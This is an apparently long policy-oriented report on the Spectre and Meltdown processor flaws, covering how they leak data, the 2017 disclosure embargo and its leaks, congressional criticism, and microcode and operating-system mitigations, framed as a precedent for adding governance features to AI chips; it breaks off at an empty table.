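# Spectre and Meltdown as a precedent for emergency hardware-security changes

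## How the flaws worked and where a chip can be changed

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. They let a program read data that the processor should keep from it, such as a password in the operating system's memory or another customer's data on the same cloud server. Both exploit speculative execution, in which a fast processor runs instructions before it knows whether the program needs them and discards the results if they aren't needed. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of devices with vulnerable chips in the billions.

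Google's security research team, Project Zero, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, according to its researcher Jann Horn (2018). Updates reached chips already in use within months. Chips with corrected circuits took roughly 15 to 25 months and dealt with only part of the problem. The episode is therefore a good case for studying how fast a security change can reach chips and what sets the pace.

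That question now also matters for AI chips. Policy researchers have proposed functions that would report where such a chip is or stop it from working without a licence, and a government might one day want them quickly. Few if any published works compare the two cases at length, so most conclusions from the comparison are inferred from the record of 2018 and after.

### How a discarded instruction leaks a byte

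A processor is much faster than main memory. Fetching a value from main memory typically takes over 100 processor cycles, by Horn's figure, and can take several hundred. Processors therefore keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A cache holds data in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually of 64 or 128 bytes. If a program reads data that is already in the cache, the processor gets it quickly. Otherwise, the processor fetches the whole line from main memory and keeps a copy for next time.

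An ordinary program has no instruction that lists what is in the cache, but it can time its own reads, and a fast read means that something used that line recently. This is a side channel, a way to learn a secret from a physical or timing effect of a computation instead of from its output. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) traces the idea to a 1973 note by the computer scientist Butler Lampson on the difficulty of stopping isolated programs from leaking information. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1970s attack on the TENEX operating system, which compared passwords character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker who could observe how far the comparison had got could guess a password one character at a time.

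Even with caches, a processor spends a lot of time waiting for memory. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a condition, and checking that condition may require a value that hasn't yet arrived from memory. The processor guesses the outcome using a branch predictor, a circuit that records how recent branches turned out. It saves a checkpoint of its registers (the handful of values it is working on) and continues down the likelier path instead of waiting. If the prediction was right, it keeps the results and has saved time; if not, it restores the checkpoint and has lost almost no time compared with waiting. A related technique, out-of-order execution, lets later instructions start while an earlier one waits for its data. Hill and colleagues note that Intel's Skylake processors can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once.

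Restoring the checkpoint undoes the changes to the registers but not those to the cache, where any line the processor fetched on the wrong path stays for a while.

A small example shows why that is enough. Suppose the secret is one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and its value is 84. The attacker sets aside 256 blocks of memory, spaced so that each falls in its own cache line, and clears them all from the cache. Then the attacker gets the processor to run two instructions speculatively. One reads the secret byte. The other uses that byte as an index and reads the block with that number, block 84. The processor then determines that neither instruction should have run and discards both results, so the attacker's program never receives the number 84. But block 84 is in the cache and the other 255 are not. The attacker times a read of each block, and the single fast read reveals the secret. The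 attacker then moves on to the next byte.

Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) ran a toy version of this in *Meltdown*, with the same value, 84, and blocks 4,096 bytes apart. They measured a cache hit only for page 84. Attackers do not always need all 256 lines. One of Horn's demonstrations leaked a single bit at a time, and two memory locations are enough for that.

To explain why nobody had ruled this out, Hill and colleagues point to how the industry has defined a correct processor since IBM's System/360 of 1964: one that gives the results its instruction set specifies, however long it takes. By that definition the vulnerable chips were working correctly. Andrew Myers of Cornell University similarly said, at a workshop that the US National Academies recorded in *Beyond Spectre* (2019), that the specifications software designers rely on describe what each layer of a computer does but leave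 out how long it takes.

### Three ways to reach the secret

The attacks use the cache trick to extract a secret that the processor has already read. They differ in how they get the processor to read it.

Meltdown, also known as variant 3, targets the kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2017, each running program's address space usually included the kernel's memory, because that made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A permission bit on each page of memory marked the kernel's pages as off limits, and a program that tried to read one triggered an exception and normally crashed. On vulnerable chips, the exception took effect only when the instruction's results became final. By then the processor had already fetched the forbidden byte and passed it to the instructions that followed, which could use its value to choose which of 256 blocks of memory to load. The attacker's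 program only had to survive the exception and time a read of each block to find the one that had been loaded, which revealed the byte.

The kernel commonly had all of the machine's physical memory mapped into its address space, so a program that could read kernel memory could read nearly everything on the machine. Lipp and colleagues read between 3.2 and 503 kibibytes a second, depending on the machine. At those speeds, reading a gibibyte would take between 35 minutes and almost four days. *Meltdown* (2018), the original paper, reports successful attacks on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. Most Intel processors were vulnerable, as were all of IBM's Power line and some Arm-based designs, including some from Apple and Samsung, but AMD's processors were not.

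Spectre variant 1 exploits a bounds check in a victim program. For example, a program might accept a number from outside and use it to pick an item from a list, after first checking that the number is within the list's range. The attacker sends valid numbers until the branch predictor predicts that the check will pass, then sends a number far outside the range when the list's length is not in the cache, which delays the check. In the meantime, the processor continues as if the check had passed. It reads whatever is at the out-of-range position and leaves a trace of that value in the cache if the code then uses it as another index. The victim's code contains no mistake, since the check does reject the number once it finishes.

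Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second this way on a Surface Pro tablet. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read the private memory of the browser process in which it ran. The vulnerable pattern is hard to spot by eye because its pieces need not be close together. On the same tablet, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak. Variant 1 requires the victim to contain the right kind of code or the attacker to be able to put it there. When Horn wrote up the findings, Project Zero had not found an exploitable instance in existing code. Its attack on the Linux kernel used a facility that lets ordinary users give the kernel small programs to run.

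Variant 2 abuses indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor predicts the destination address from a table of where earlier jumps went. On the chips the researchers tested, different programs shared this table, and it identified each jump by only part of its address. An attacker could therefore make jumps in their own program that the predictor could not tell apart from a jump in the victim. When the victim reached its own jump, the processor speculatively ran code at an address the attacker had chosen. The attacker needed that address to contain a gadget, a piece of the victim's existing code that reads memory and affects the cache. Gadgets were not scarce, since even a very simple Windows program carries several megabytes of shared library code to search.

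For cloud companies this was the most alarming of the three. Horn describes an attack on an Intel server chip that ran inside a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer these companies rent out, and read the host system's memory at around 1,500 bytes a second. The attack needed full control of the virtual machine, a specific version of the host's software and 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, but these requirements would do little to reassure a company that rents such machines to strangers.

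Meltdown and Spectre call for different repairs. Meltdown comes from a permission check that acts too late, and a designer can make it act sooner. AMD was already selling fast processors that did not have the flaw. In a later abridged version of their paper, Kocher, Horn and colleagues trace Spectre to a combination of widely used features rather than an error in any one component. A chip that refused all speculative access to kernel memory would still be vulnerable to Spectre, because the victim reads only memory it is allowed to read. Closing off the cache would not be enough either, because a discarded instruction can also leave traces in the timing of the arithmetic units or the memory bus. Chipmakers could give up speculation altogether, but Hill and colleagues doubt that anyone could then build a competitive processor.

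For this reason, Kocher and colleagues called any software or microcode countermeasure a "stop-gap". They wrote that sound solutions would need new processor designs and new instruction-set rules on what a processor may reveal. So on the day of disclosure, both short-term patches and longer-term design changes were already in view.

### The layers at which a chip's behaviour can change

Whoever wants to change how a chip behaves has six places to do it, listed here from the outermost to the deepest.

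| Layer | Who can make the change | Does it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Developers of each program, browser or compiler | Yes, one program at a time |
| Operating system | Microsoft, Apple, Linux developers and other system makers | Yes, once the owner installs the update |
| Microcode and firmware | The chipmaker, often with the computer maker | Yes, within limits that the chip's designers set |
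| Circuit board | The computer or server maker | Only if someone opens the machine and changes parts |
| New stepping | The chipmaker and its factory | No |
| New design | The chipmaker and its factory | No |

Application code is the easiest layer to change, but fixing it everywhere is harder than at any other layer. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into instructions, can add barriers against variant 1, but developers must then recompile and redistribute every program at risk, and old software may have nobody left to do this. An operating system update has a much wider effect because it changes the conditions under which all programs run. The main defence against Meltdown is an operating system change that removes the kernel from each program's address space. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that the inventors of this defence had designed it for another purpose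 before anyone knew of Meltdown.

A computer has two kinds of updatable code below the operating system. Firmware starts and manages a device. Microcode sits inside the processor and defines how some instructions behave. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (Mosier, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) explains that x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, typically translate each instruction into one or more smaller steps. For some instructions, microcode supplies those steps. A chipmaker can therefore change how an instruction behaves, or add a control that the operating system can use, without changing the circuits. Designers also include hidden switches, known as chicken bits, that can turn off individual features if they prove faulty. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says a modern processor may have thousands of them.

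Microcode is the deepest layer that an update can reach. Ernie Brickell, who used to run a security architecture review team at Intel, described its limits at the National Academies workshop. The chipmaker encrypts each microcode patch, and the processor verifies and installs it at reboot. Some hardware can never be patched, such as the circuit that verifies the patches. A patch can change only what the designers routed through microcode years earlier, before they knew what would go wrong. It also has no effect until somebody installs it, and Brickell noted that the administrators of some critical systems never do, because they fear an outage more than an attack.

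Repairing Spectre and Meltdown did not involve the circuit board, since both flaws are inside the processor, but other kinds of change may involve it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI chips that can find their own position by GPS are two to four years away, and notes that they would need an antenna. A download cannot add an antenna to a server that is already running, whether the antenna belongs on the chip or on the board beside it.

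The last two layers involve the circuits themselves. A factory prints a chip's circuits through a set of patterned plates called masks. For a new stepping, the chipmaker revises some of the masks and keeps selling essentially the same chip, often under the same name. A new design reworks whole parts of the processor and takes longer. Product names don't reliably show which of the two a buyer is getting, because chipmakers sometimes market a light revision as a new generation. Either way, the change exists only in newly made chips. The chips already in use, called the installed base, keep the old circuits until their owners replace them. Even after engineers have found a fix, hardware "may take months, or even years, to replace or patch", as Hill and colleagues put it.

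Deeper changes are slower, but they are not always more complete. The boundary between a web page and the browser that displays it exists only in software, and the processor has no information about it. New circuits alone therefore cannot protect that boundary, so programmers will still have to deal with part of variant 1, however much the hardware improves.

### Chip governance features

The same layers can also be changed for purposes other than repair. A chip governance feature is a function on or near an AI chip that lets an outside party verify or restrict where or how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes several, including location verification and offline licensing. Location verification checks where a chip is, for instance by timing its signed replies to servers at known places, and could help detect chips smuggled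 past export controls. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version of offline licensing that a firmware update could deliver. By its estimate, existing AI chips might support this within a year if they can already verify their firmware, refuse to go back to older versions of it, and store data securely when the power is off. Here too, the faster option has a drawback, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates firmware licensing on current chips as very unlikely to be secure against a state.

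## June 2017 to January 2018: seven months of secret preparation

Some of the largest technology companies had been preparing for seven months when the public first heard of Spectre and Meltdown. They worked under an embargo, an agreement among informed parties to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Any assessment of how fast the industry responded has to include those months and separate the time spent on repairs from the time spent on waiting or on the secrecy itself. The companies later explained their actions in letters to Congress, and people they had left out gave less flattering accounts.

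### The report and its deadline

Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, confirmed Horn's starting date of 1 June 2017 to the US Senate in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018). But the report the chipmakers received that day covered only Spectre. Horn's team had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely. They tested the idea later and reported Meltdown before 28 July, so engineers may have started on Meltdown up to eight weeks after Spectre.

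Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so the deadline would have fallen at the end of August. In a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Intel (2018) wrote that Project Zero extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing mitigations. The extension brought the total to 222 days. The committee had also asked AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft the same questions, and their answers broadly agreed with Intel's. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018), the companies attributed the extension to the "complex nature of the vulnerability and mitigations".

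Google set the disclosure date, but Intel and Arm at least helped decide who would hear before then. Intel chose which of its customers to brief and how much to tell them, and required them to keep the information confidential until 9 January. Arm made similar choices about its customers. Most of the later complaints are about these choices rather than the date.

### A slowly widening circle

The chipmakers generally told other companies about the flaws when they needed those companies' help. Arm, for example, licenses its instruction set to some partners that design their own processors. It could not tell whether those designs were vulnerable, so it told these partners within 10 days. Other partners manufacture processors that Arm has designed in full. Arm knew that the flaws affected these partners and that they would not have to write their own mitigations, so it did not tell them until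 January 2018.

Intel also worked in stages, beginning with a core group. Once the mitigations had taken shape, it briefed computer makers and cloud providers so that they could test and install them. Intel had to take this second step because it sells components and depends on its customers to deliver updates to users.

The most detailed account of how the news reached operating-system developers is a month-by-month timeline that Linux kernel maintainer Thomas Gleixner presented at the developer conference Kernel Recipes (2019). The table combines this timeline with Kim's testimony and Intel's letter.

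| When | Who learned of the flaws | What they learned, or on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm, then companies that design their own Arm-based processors | Spectre first; Meltdown reached the chipmakers by late July |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others | Under embargo |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other vendors | Could not talk to each other |
| October | Maintainers of Linux's code for x86 processors | Part of the information on Meltdown |
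| January 2018 | Manufacturers of Arm's finished designs | Received mitigations from Arm |
| 3 January 2018 | The US government's computer emergency team | From the public disclosure |

Gleixner's early dates are probably rough. He writes that Intel learned of the flaws in July, which is a month too late. According to Bloomberg's reconstruction, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2018), Intel told Microsoft soon after 1 June. Gleixner's order of events is more reliable than his months, and it shows that Linux developers were told late.

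That is odd because Linux runs most cloud servers, where Spectre and Meltdown were most dangerous. Gleixner's entry for August quotes an unnamed speaker: "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that". Red Hat and SUSE, which both sell versions of Linux, learned of the flaws in September, but Intel assigned a separate team to each vendor and the vendors could not share information with each other. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the kernel, said that some kernel developers first heard rumours on 25 October. According to Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response* (2018), he added that even the rumours reached them only because another large operating-system vendor had put pressure on Intel.

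The chipmakers may have had a reason to hesitate before telling Linux developers, who accept an embargo of only seven days for ordinary security bugs, or 14 in exceptional cases. Intel needed months. Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle such flaws. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), he said that coordinators sometimes withhold news from a vendor whose disclosure policy does not fit a long embargo, and that this might have been a factor here.

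The kernel developers denied that their own habits were to blame. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Lutomirski (2018) wrote that "we weren't allowed to have a sane process". Another developer on the same mailing list, Ksummit-discuss, pointed to L1TF, a related flaw handled later in 2018, when the kernel developers set up an encrypted mailing list and could work together more or less normally. The developer asked any company in control of such a flaw to tell the kernel developers everything in good time and not to limit who could talk to whom. L1TF suggests that developers can cooperate normally during a long embargo. If so, some of the delay in 2017 came from how Intel ran the embargo and was avoidable.

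### Rediscovery and leaks

While the companies worked, outside researchers were investigating the same flaws. Anders Fogh, a malware researcher at a German security company, had been discussing the possibility of such flaws since August 2016 with a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria. The team was doubtful, and one member, Daniel Gruss, recalled telling Fogh that chipmakers would have found such an obvious hole in testing. On 28 July 2017, Fogh published a blog post describing a failed attempt to read kernel memory through speculative execution. The post attracted little attention.

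Four months later, a former Intel engineer named Thomas Prescher discussed the post with friends in Dresden, then went home, tried it and had it working by two in the morning. The Graz team got its own version to work on 3 December and reported it to Intel the next day, at about the same time as Prescher's employer, Cyberus Technology. Intel took until 13 December to reply that others had found the problem first, and let the two teams join the coordinated response only after they pressed for it.

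It is unclear how much protection the embargo was still giving by the end. Intel wrote that it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. But Kim told the Senate that Arm cannot detect whether someone has used them, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. A skilled engineer had turned a public blog post into a working attack in one evening, and a criminal or an intelligence agency could presumably have done the same.

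Outsiders could also find clues in the repair. The main defence against Meltdown grew out of KAISER, a patch the Graz team had built earlier in 2017 to stop attackers from locating the kernel in memory, a much smaller problem. In the autumn the team noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing to get it into Linux, sometimes without explaining why. Gruss said that Amazon had found one patch that increased the time for certain operations by about 400 percent and still wanted every Linux user to have it. Such a slowdown made no sense for the problem KAISER was meant to solve. The Graz researchers concluded that the companies knew of a worse problem, and started looking for it.

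Anyone could watch this happen, because Linux developers post their changes and most of their discussions publicly, according to a Verge article reposted on MalwareTips. In November, the researcher Alex Ionescu noticed a similar defence in a test version of Windows. *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (Corbet, 2018) says that rumours of a secret processor flaw were going round before then. On 20 December, *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (2017), on the Linux news site LWN, predicted that developers would add the defence to older, stable versions of the kernel "in a relative hurry". Developers do not usually rush a change that slows everything down, and one observer quoted by Willison (2018) thought it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Just after Christmas, an AMD developer submitted a Linux patch that came very close to revealing the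 flaw, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on TechPowerUp.

The Register, a technology news site, pieced the story together on 2 January 2018. Slashdot's *'Kernel Memory Leaking' Intel Processor Design Flaw Forces Linux, Windows Redesign* quoted its report that a bug in a decade of Intel processors let ordinary programs learn some of the contents of kernel memory, and that the remedy was to separate the kernel's memory completely. The Register had not found Spectre or a working attack, but an attacker who read its report would have known where to look.

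Google published the next day, six days early. In *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), it explained that public reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of exploitation. Engineers who had expected another week had less than 24 hours, as some recalled in Black Hat's *Behind the Speculative Curtain* (2018). A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg that Intel stopped consulting its partners in the final hours. Intel issued a statement at noon Pacific time describing the problem as industry-wide. Shortly before Intel's conference call that afternoon, AMD said in its own statement that its products were at little or no risk.

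Willison found it amazing that the secret had held until a week before the planned date, given how many people knew. Manion thought a case of this size was unlikely to survive a long embargo at all. As Schneier explains in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, repairing a processor takes many companies, because computer makers and software vendors have to adapt and distribute whatever the chipmaker writes, and each additional company makes the secret harder to keep. Discretion alone could not protect the secret in open-source software, because the code was public before the explanation was.

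### What secrecy bought and whom it hurt

The secrecy gave the companies time to develop and test mitigations before attackers knew where to look. Intel wrote that "significant mitigations were already available and in place" when the news broke. Google had already updated its own systems. To avoid compatibility problems, Microsoft had warned antivirus makers some weeks earlier, according to a summary of its letter at Overclockers Club. Manion criticized the secrecy but called the process "reasonably successful" overall, because the major software and cloud companies were able to protect many users at once.

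Smaller companies and projects had less time to prepare than the firms they competed with or shared customers with, some of which had been preparing for months. Marty Puranik, the chief executive of the cloud host Atlantic.Net, says in Dubois's *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement* (2018) that Google, Amazon and Intel had known since about June, while most others probably found out just after Christmas. Atlantic.Net's staff had worked out from the Linux patches that something was coming, but they expected one bug instead of two. According to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* (2018), DigitalOcean, another cloud host, complained that the embargo had hampered it, and the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, could not estimate when their patches would be ready.

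The early disclosure surprised even some of the companies that already knew about the flaws. Puranik said that many were still testing because they thought they had until 9 January. They lost six days, less than 3 percent of the planned embargo, but they had reserved those days for finishing and checking their updates. Manion listed the lack of lead time among several reasons why many of the first updates caused serious problems. The surprise also led security staff everywhere to drop other work, some of it possibly more urgent, to find out what had happened.

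### The complaint from Congress

The House committee wrote to the seven companies on 24 January 2018 and published their replies on 22 February. None of the seven had told CERT/CC or the government's emergency team, US-CERT, before the disclosure. Intel wrote that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but that the leak came first. It gave no date for the planned briefing.

Meanwhile, Intel had told some Chinese companies about the flaws. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) raised this in letters of 15 February, citing a Wall Street Journal report that "a handful of Chinese customers" had heard before the US government. The committee's chairman, John Thune, named Huawei at a hearing on 11 July. Huawei makes computers that needed updates, and Thune allowed that including it was "perhaps necessary". The senators worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws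 this way and used them, but neither the letters nor the reports of the hearing contain evidence that it did. Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, still called the sequence "totally unacceptable", according to Bay News 9 (2018).

Thune told the hearing that IBM was the only company to report contacting the US government before 3 January, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help. This is consistent with the House's findings, because IBM was not one of the seven companies that had answered the House. MeriTalk (2018), which reported Thune's remarks, also reported Kim as saying that Arm had notified the government in advance. Kim's written testimony contradicts this. Arm gave no notice of the original flaws but did give notice of a fourth variant later in 2018, and MeriTalk probably confused the two. Intel declined to attend, although it could have answered most of the senators'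 questions.

The companies argued in their defence that every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Intel argued that early notice to the operators of power plants, hospitals and similar facilities would not have produced mitigations any sooner, and that the flaws posed little risk to most industrial control systems, which do not run untrusted code. But an operator that cannot help write a patch may still need weeks to test one, as Thune and Greg Walden, the chairman of the House committee, pointed out in a letter to CERT/CC. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes the letter. Intel went further on technology companies, writing that wider notice to them was unlikely to have sped up installation either. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened at FreeBSD and the smaller cloud hosts.

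Manion accepted that telling more organisations increases the risk of a leak, but disputed by how much. CERT/CC usually tells more organisations than the chipmakers did, and over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by the organisations it had told, and none by US-CERT. Few of those flaws can have been as valuable to an attacker as Meltdown, so the record is encouraging but not conclusive. At the hearing, Manion said the delay in telling the government was "probably too long", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

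Deciding which governments to tell is also awkward, because a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and a company with customers in many countries may not want to favour one. Manion mentioned an existing compromise, a Microsoft programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of vulnerability disclosures. Under the original schedule, that notice would have gone out on 4 January, one day after the public found out.

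Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report such flaws promptly. Thune preferred to avoid legislation. By then the companies had begun to change their practice, and several had told the government about newer variants more than a month before disclosure.

### How much of the time was engineering

The embargo lasted 216 days, from the first report to disclosure, but its length is a poor measure of the work. Arm confirmed the flaws within days, and Intel spent June and July on a detailed analysis. The letters and testimony contain almost no dates for the engineering that followed.

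The Linux defence against Meltdown is the exception, because so much of the work was public. The Graz team had a version of KAISER by the middle of 2017, before anyone outside the companies knew it would be needed. Developers posted it for inclusion in the kernel in October, cleaned it up in November and gradually merged it in December. The kernel developers had ten weeks, counting from the rumours of 25 October. They managed it that quickly because the design already existed, and they might have finished earlier if Intel had told them in the summer. Microsoft had a comparable defence in its test version by November, three months after it learned of the flaws according to Gleixner's dates, or about five according to Bloomberg's.

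There is no such record for microcode. Gleixner lists the wait for firmware and microcode updates as a reason embargoes on hardware flaws run long, and that wait may have pushed the date into January, but Intel does not break down the time in its letter. The letter's only measure of effort is "thousands of person hours across multiple companies". Taken literally, that could be a few people working full time for a year, which seems far too low for a response on this scale.

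Engineers therefore needed less than the 216 days for the Meltdown defence in Linux, which many of the right people could not work on until October. Spectre needed more time, and the work was unfinished when the embargo ended. Four weeks after disclosure, Intel told the House committee that its engineers were still working "around the clock" to improve the mitigations.

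## January 2018: what software and microcode could repair

On the day of the disclosure, Intel told analysts in *Side Channel Analysis Security issue* (2018) that the mitigations would include system software and firmware updates, as well as future hardware. Computers already in use had to rely on the updates, and no single layer could deal with all three flaws.

A white paper that Intel (2018) published the same month set out a repair for each flaw. The table arranges them by layer.

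| Flaw | Individual programs | Operating system | Microcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | Barriers after risky bounds checks | The same barriers in the system's own code | No repair |
| Spectre variant 2 | Retpoline, a safer substitute for indirect branches | Retpoline in the system's own code, or use of the new microcode controls | New controls over branch prediction (IBRS, IBPB and STIBP) |
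| Meltdown | No repair | Page-table isolation (KAISER, later KPTI) | No repair |

Microcode helped with only one of the three. The reason lies in what a microcode update can and cannot change.

### How a microcode update works

Chipmakers keep their microcode secret, so much of the public knowledge comes from researchers who have reverse-engineered it. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) studied AMD's K8 and K10 processors, which date from 2003 to 2013 and have no strong cryptographic protection for their microcode updates. In these chips, fixed circuits translate simple, common instructions directly. For complex or rare ones, the chip looks up a stored sequence of small steps in a read-only memory. The contents of that memory are built into the wiring at the factory and cannot be changed afterwards.

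An update gets around this by redirecting the processor. The processor has a small writable memory for patches and a few match registers, each of which can hold one address in the read-only memory. When the processor reaches an address held in a match register, it continues from the patch memory instead. The patch can add something, such as an input check, and then jump back to the original sequence, or it can replace the sequence entirely. An update for the K8 can redirect the processor at up to eight addresses.

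Microcode patches have to fit in a small memory. Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, found that the K8's patch memory holds 32 groups of three steps, while its read-only memory holds 3,840 groups. Because patch memory is writable, those 32 groups take up about as much of the chip as 256 read-only ones. In Goldmont, a later low-power Intel design, Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, in *CustomProcessingUnit*, counted 128 groups of patch space, 7,936 read-only groups, and up to 64 detours.

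The main limit is that a patch can redirect only instructions that use microcode, and a bigger patch memory would not change that. Koppe and colleagues could intercept those instructions but were unsure whether the ones translated by fixed circuits could be intercepted. Most instructions are of this simpler kind. Gwennap (1997) reported this about Intel's P6 family, the first Intel processors with patchable microcode, and added that patches could not fix a large majority of bugs. Intel had built the patch mechanism for its own debugging. It began allowing patches on customers' machines after a division error in the earlier Pentium processor forced it to offer replacements for millions of chips, at a cost of up to $475 million. Intel admitted that a microcode patch could not have repaired that error either.

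The patch memory generally loses its contents at every reset, so the computer has to load the update each time it starts. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* describes several points at which this can happen. Intel prefers the earliest, when the processor finds the update in the firmware's storage chip and loads it before running the firmware's first instruction. If the operating system has a newer version, it should load that early in its startup, before any application or virtual machine runs. Administrators who need to avoid a restart can also load an update on a running server. An owner whose computer maker never issues new firmware may therefore still get new microcode through the operating system.

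Each microcode update generally includes all earlier fixes for the same stepping, so the fixes accumulate while the patch memory stays the same size. Gwennap foresaw that the oldest steppings might run out of room.

Intel's processors accept only microcode updates signed by Intel, which they decrypt internally. In the National Academies' *Hardware and Software Engineering Assumptions at Risk* (2019), Brickell says that the encryption protects more than trade secrets. It also makes it harder for attackers to work out a flaw from its fix, which protects owners who are slow to install the update. The Linux defence against Meltdown lacked this protection because developers had to discuss it in public. However, many Intel processors share the same decryption key, and Brickell thought that a sophisticated adversary might discover it, probably without leaving any evidence.

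### Meltdown: taking the kernel off the map

At first, nobody outside the chipmakers knew for certain whether microcode could repair Meltdown. Lipp and colleagues wrote that there was no documentation on whether a fix needed completely new hardware. The Register reported on 2 January that a microcode update apparently couldn't address the flaw. Intel's white paper proposed an operating system change and didn't mention a microcode repair.

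Microcode probably could not repair Meltdown because a patch cannot reach the flaw, though this is an inference from how microcode works. Programs read from memory so often that fixed circuits handle the reads, and the faulty permission check is part of those circuits. MIT's *Meltdown FAQ* suggests changing them to pass on a zero instead of the forbidden value, but that requires a new chip. Kocher and colleagues thought a patch might be able to take the cruder step of disabling speculative execution, which would make the processor significantly slower. Lipp and colleagues considered switching off out-of-order execution and expected the effect on performance to be "devastating". They also considered making every read wait for its permission check, which would slow down every fetch from memory.

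Developers could not solve the problem by correcting the kernel's code either, because, as Intel explains in its guidance for developers, the attack takes place entirely in code that the attacker controls. Their only remaining option was to stop relying on the permission check and "simply remove the data instead".

A processor uses page tables to translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. Page-table isolation gives each program two sets of page tables instead of one that includes the kernel. The set used while the program runs covers the program's own memory and only the small part of the kernel needed to enter and leave it. The other set covers the whole kernel. The operating system switches to it when the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel) or a device interrupts, and switches back afterwards. A Meltdown attack then fails because kernel addresses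 outside that small part have no mapping while the program runs, so the processor has nothing to fetch. Lipp and colleagues tested this and found no leak outside that part.

The Graz team had built KAISER, the first form of this defence, to stop attackers from locating the kernel by timing how the processor responded to different addresses. *KASLR is Dead* (2017) reports that KAISER eliminated the leak in every case tested on recent Intel chips. Gruss posted the patch to the Linux kernel mailing list on 4 May 2017 (Gruss, 2017), four weeks before Horn reported Spectre to the chipmakers.

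Even so, the patch was far from ready for use on millions of computers. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) explain in *Kernel Isolation* that the Graz team had developed it mainly on virtual machines and one ordinary Intel system, to show that the approach was sound. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer, then developed it further. Corbet (2017) reported in *KAISER* on 15 November that the original had not been suitable for the main version of Linux and that Hansen's heavily modified patch was in its third revision.

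Much of the rework consisted of finding a test that crashed the kernel, fixing the cause and moving on to the next test. Some of the problems came from rare events. For example, certain urgent interrupts can arrive at almost any moment, including after the kernel has switched to the program's map but before it has handed over control. The kernel is then running with the wrong map, and the code that handles the interrupt has to work out which map to restore. Almost all the tests that exposed such problems already existed.

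The developers also had to close a gap that had mattered less for KAISER's original purpose. KAISER left each program's kernel stack, which the kernel uses as working memory, in the program's memory map, where an attacker using Meltdown might have read its contents. The finished version, which Linux developers renamed KPTI, uses small separate stacks for entering and leaving the kernel, and these hold much less data. A company that had installed the May 2017 patch would therefore have had a system that was less stable and exposed more data to Meltdown than one running KPTI.

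Microsoft's and Apple's kernels differ too much from Linux for them to reuse more than the idea, so Microsoft wrote its own version, called KVA Shadow, and Apple wrote Double Map. Some antivirus programs and other software that relied on Windows internals had compatibility problems until later updates, because they assumed that the kernel and the program shared one memory map. Apple also had to protect the Arm-based chips in its mobile devices. On those chips, its kernel keeps a single set of page tables and narrows the range of addresses they cover each time it returns control to a program.

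None of these versions hides the kernel completely, because x86 processors need part of it to stay mapped in order to enter and leave it. Lipp and colleagues noted that this part holds no passwords or similar secrets but may contain kernel addresses, and that one leaked address can be enough to work out where the rest of the kernel is. They still recommended installing the defence everywhere immediately. In their later article, they describe the software countermeasures as basically ways to avoid using the faulty hardware feature.

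### Variant 2: new controls over branch prediction

Page-table isolation does not stop Spectre, because a victim's own memory cannot be removed from its page tables. To stop variant 2, the defender has to prevent the attacker from influencing the victim's branch predictions.

An obvious defence is to clear the branch predictor whenever the processor switches from one program to another. Kocher and colleagues considered this in their original paper but knew of no defined way for software to do it, and they called the practicality of microcode fixes "unknown". Intel's microcode update provided a way by adding registers to existing processors, which an operating system can write to in order to restrict or clear the predictions. Intel (2018) defines three controls in a specification published in May.

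| Control | What it does | When software uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
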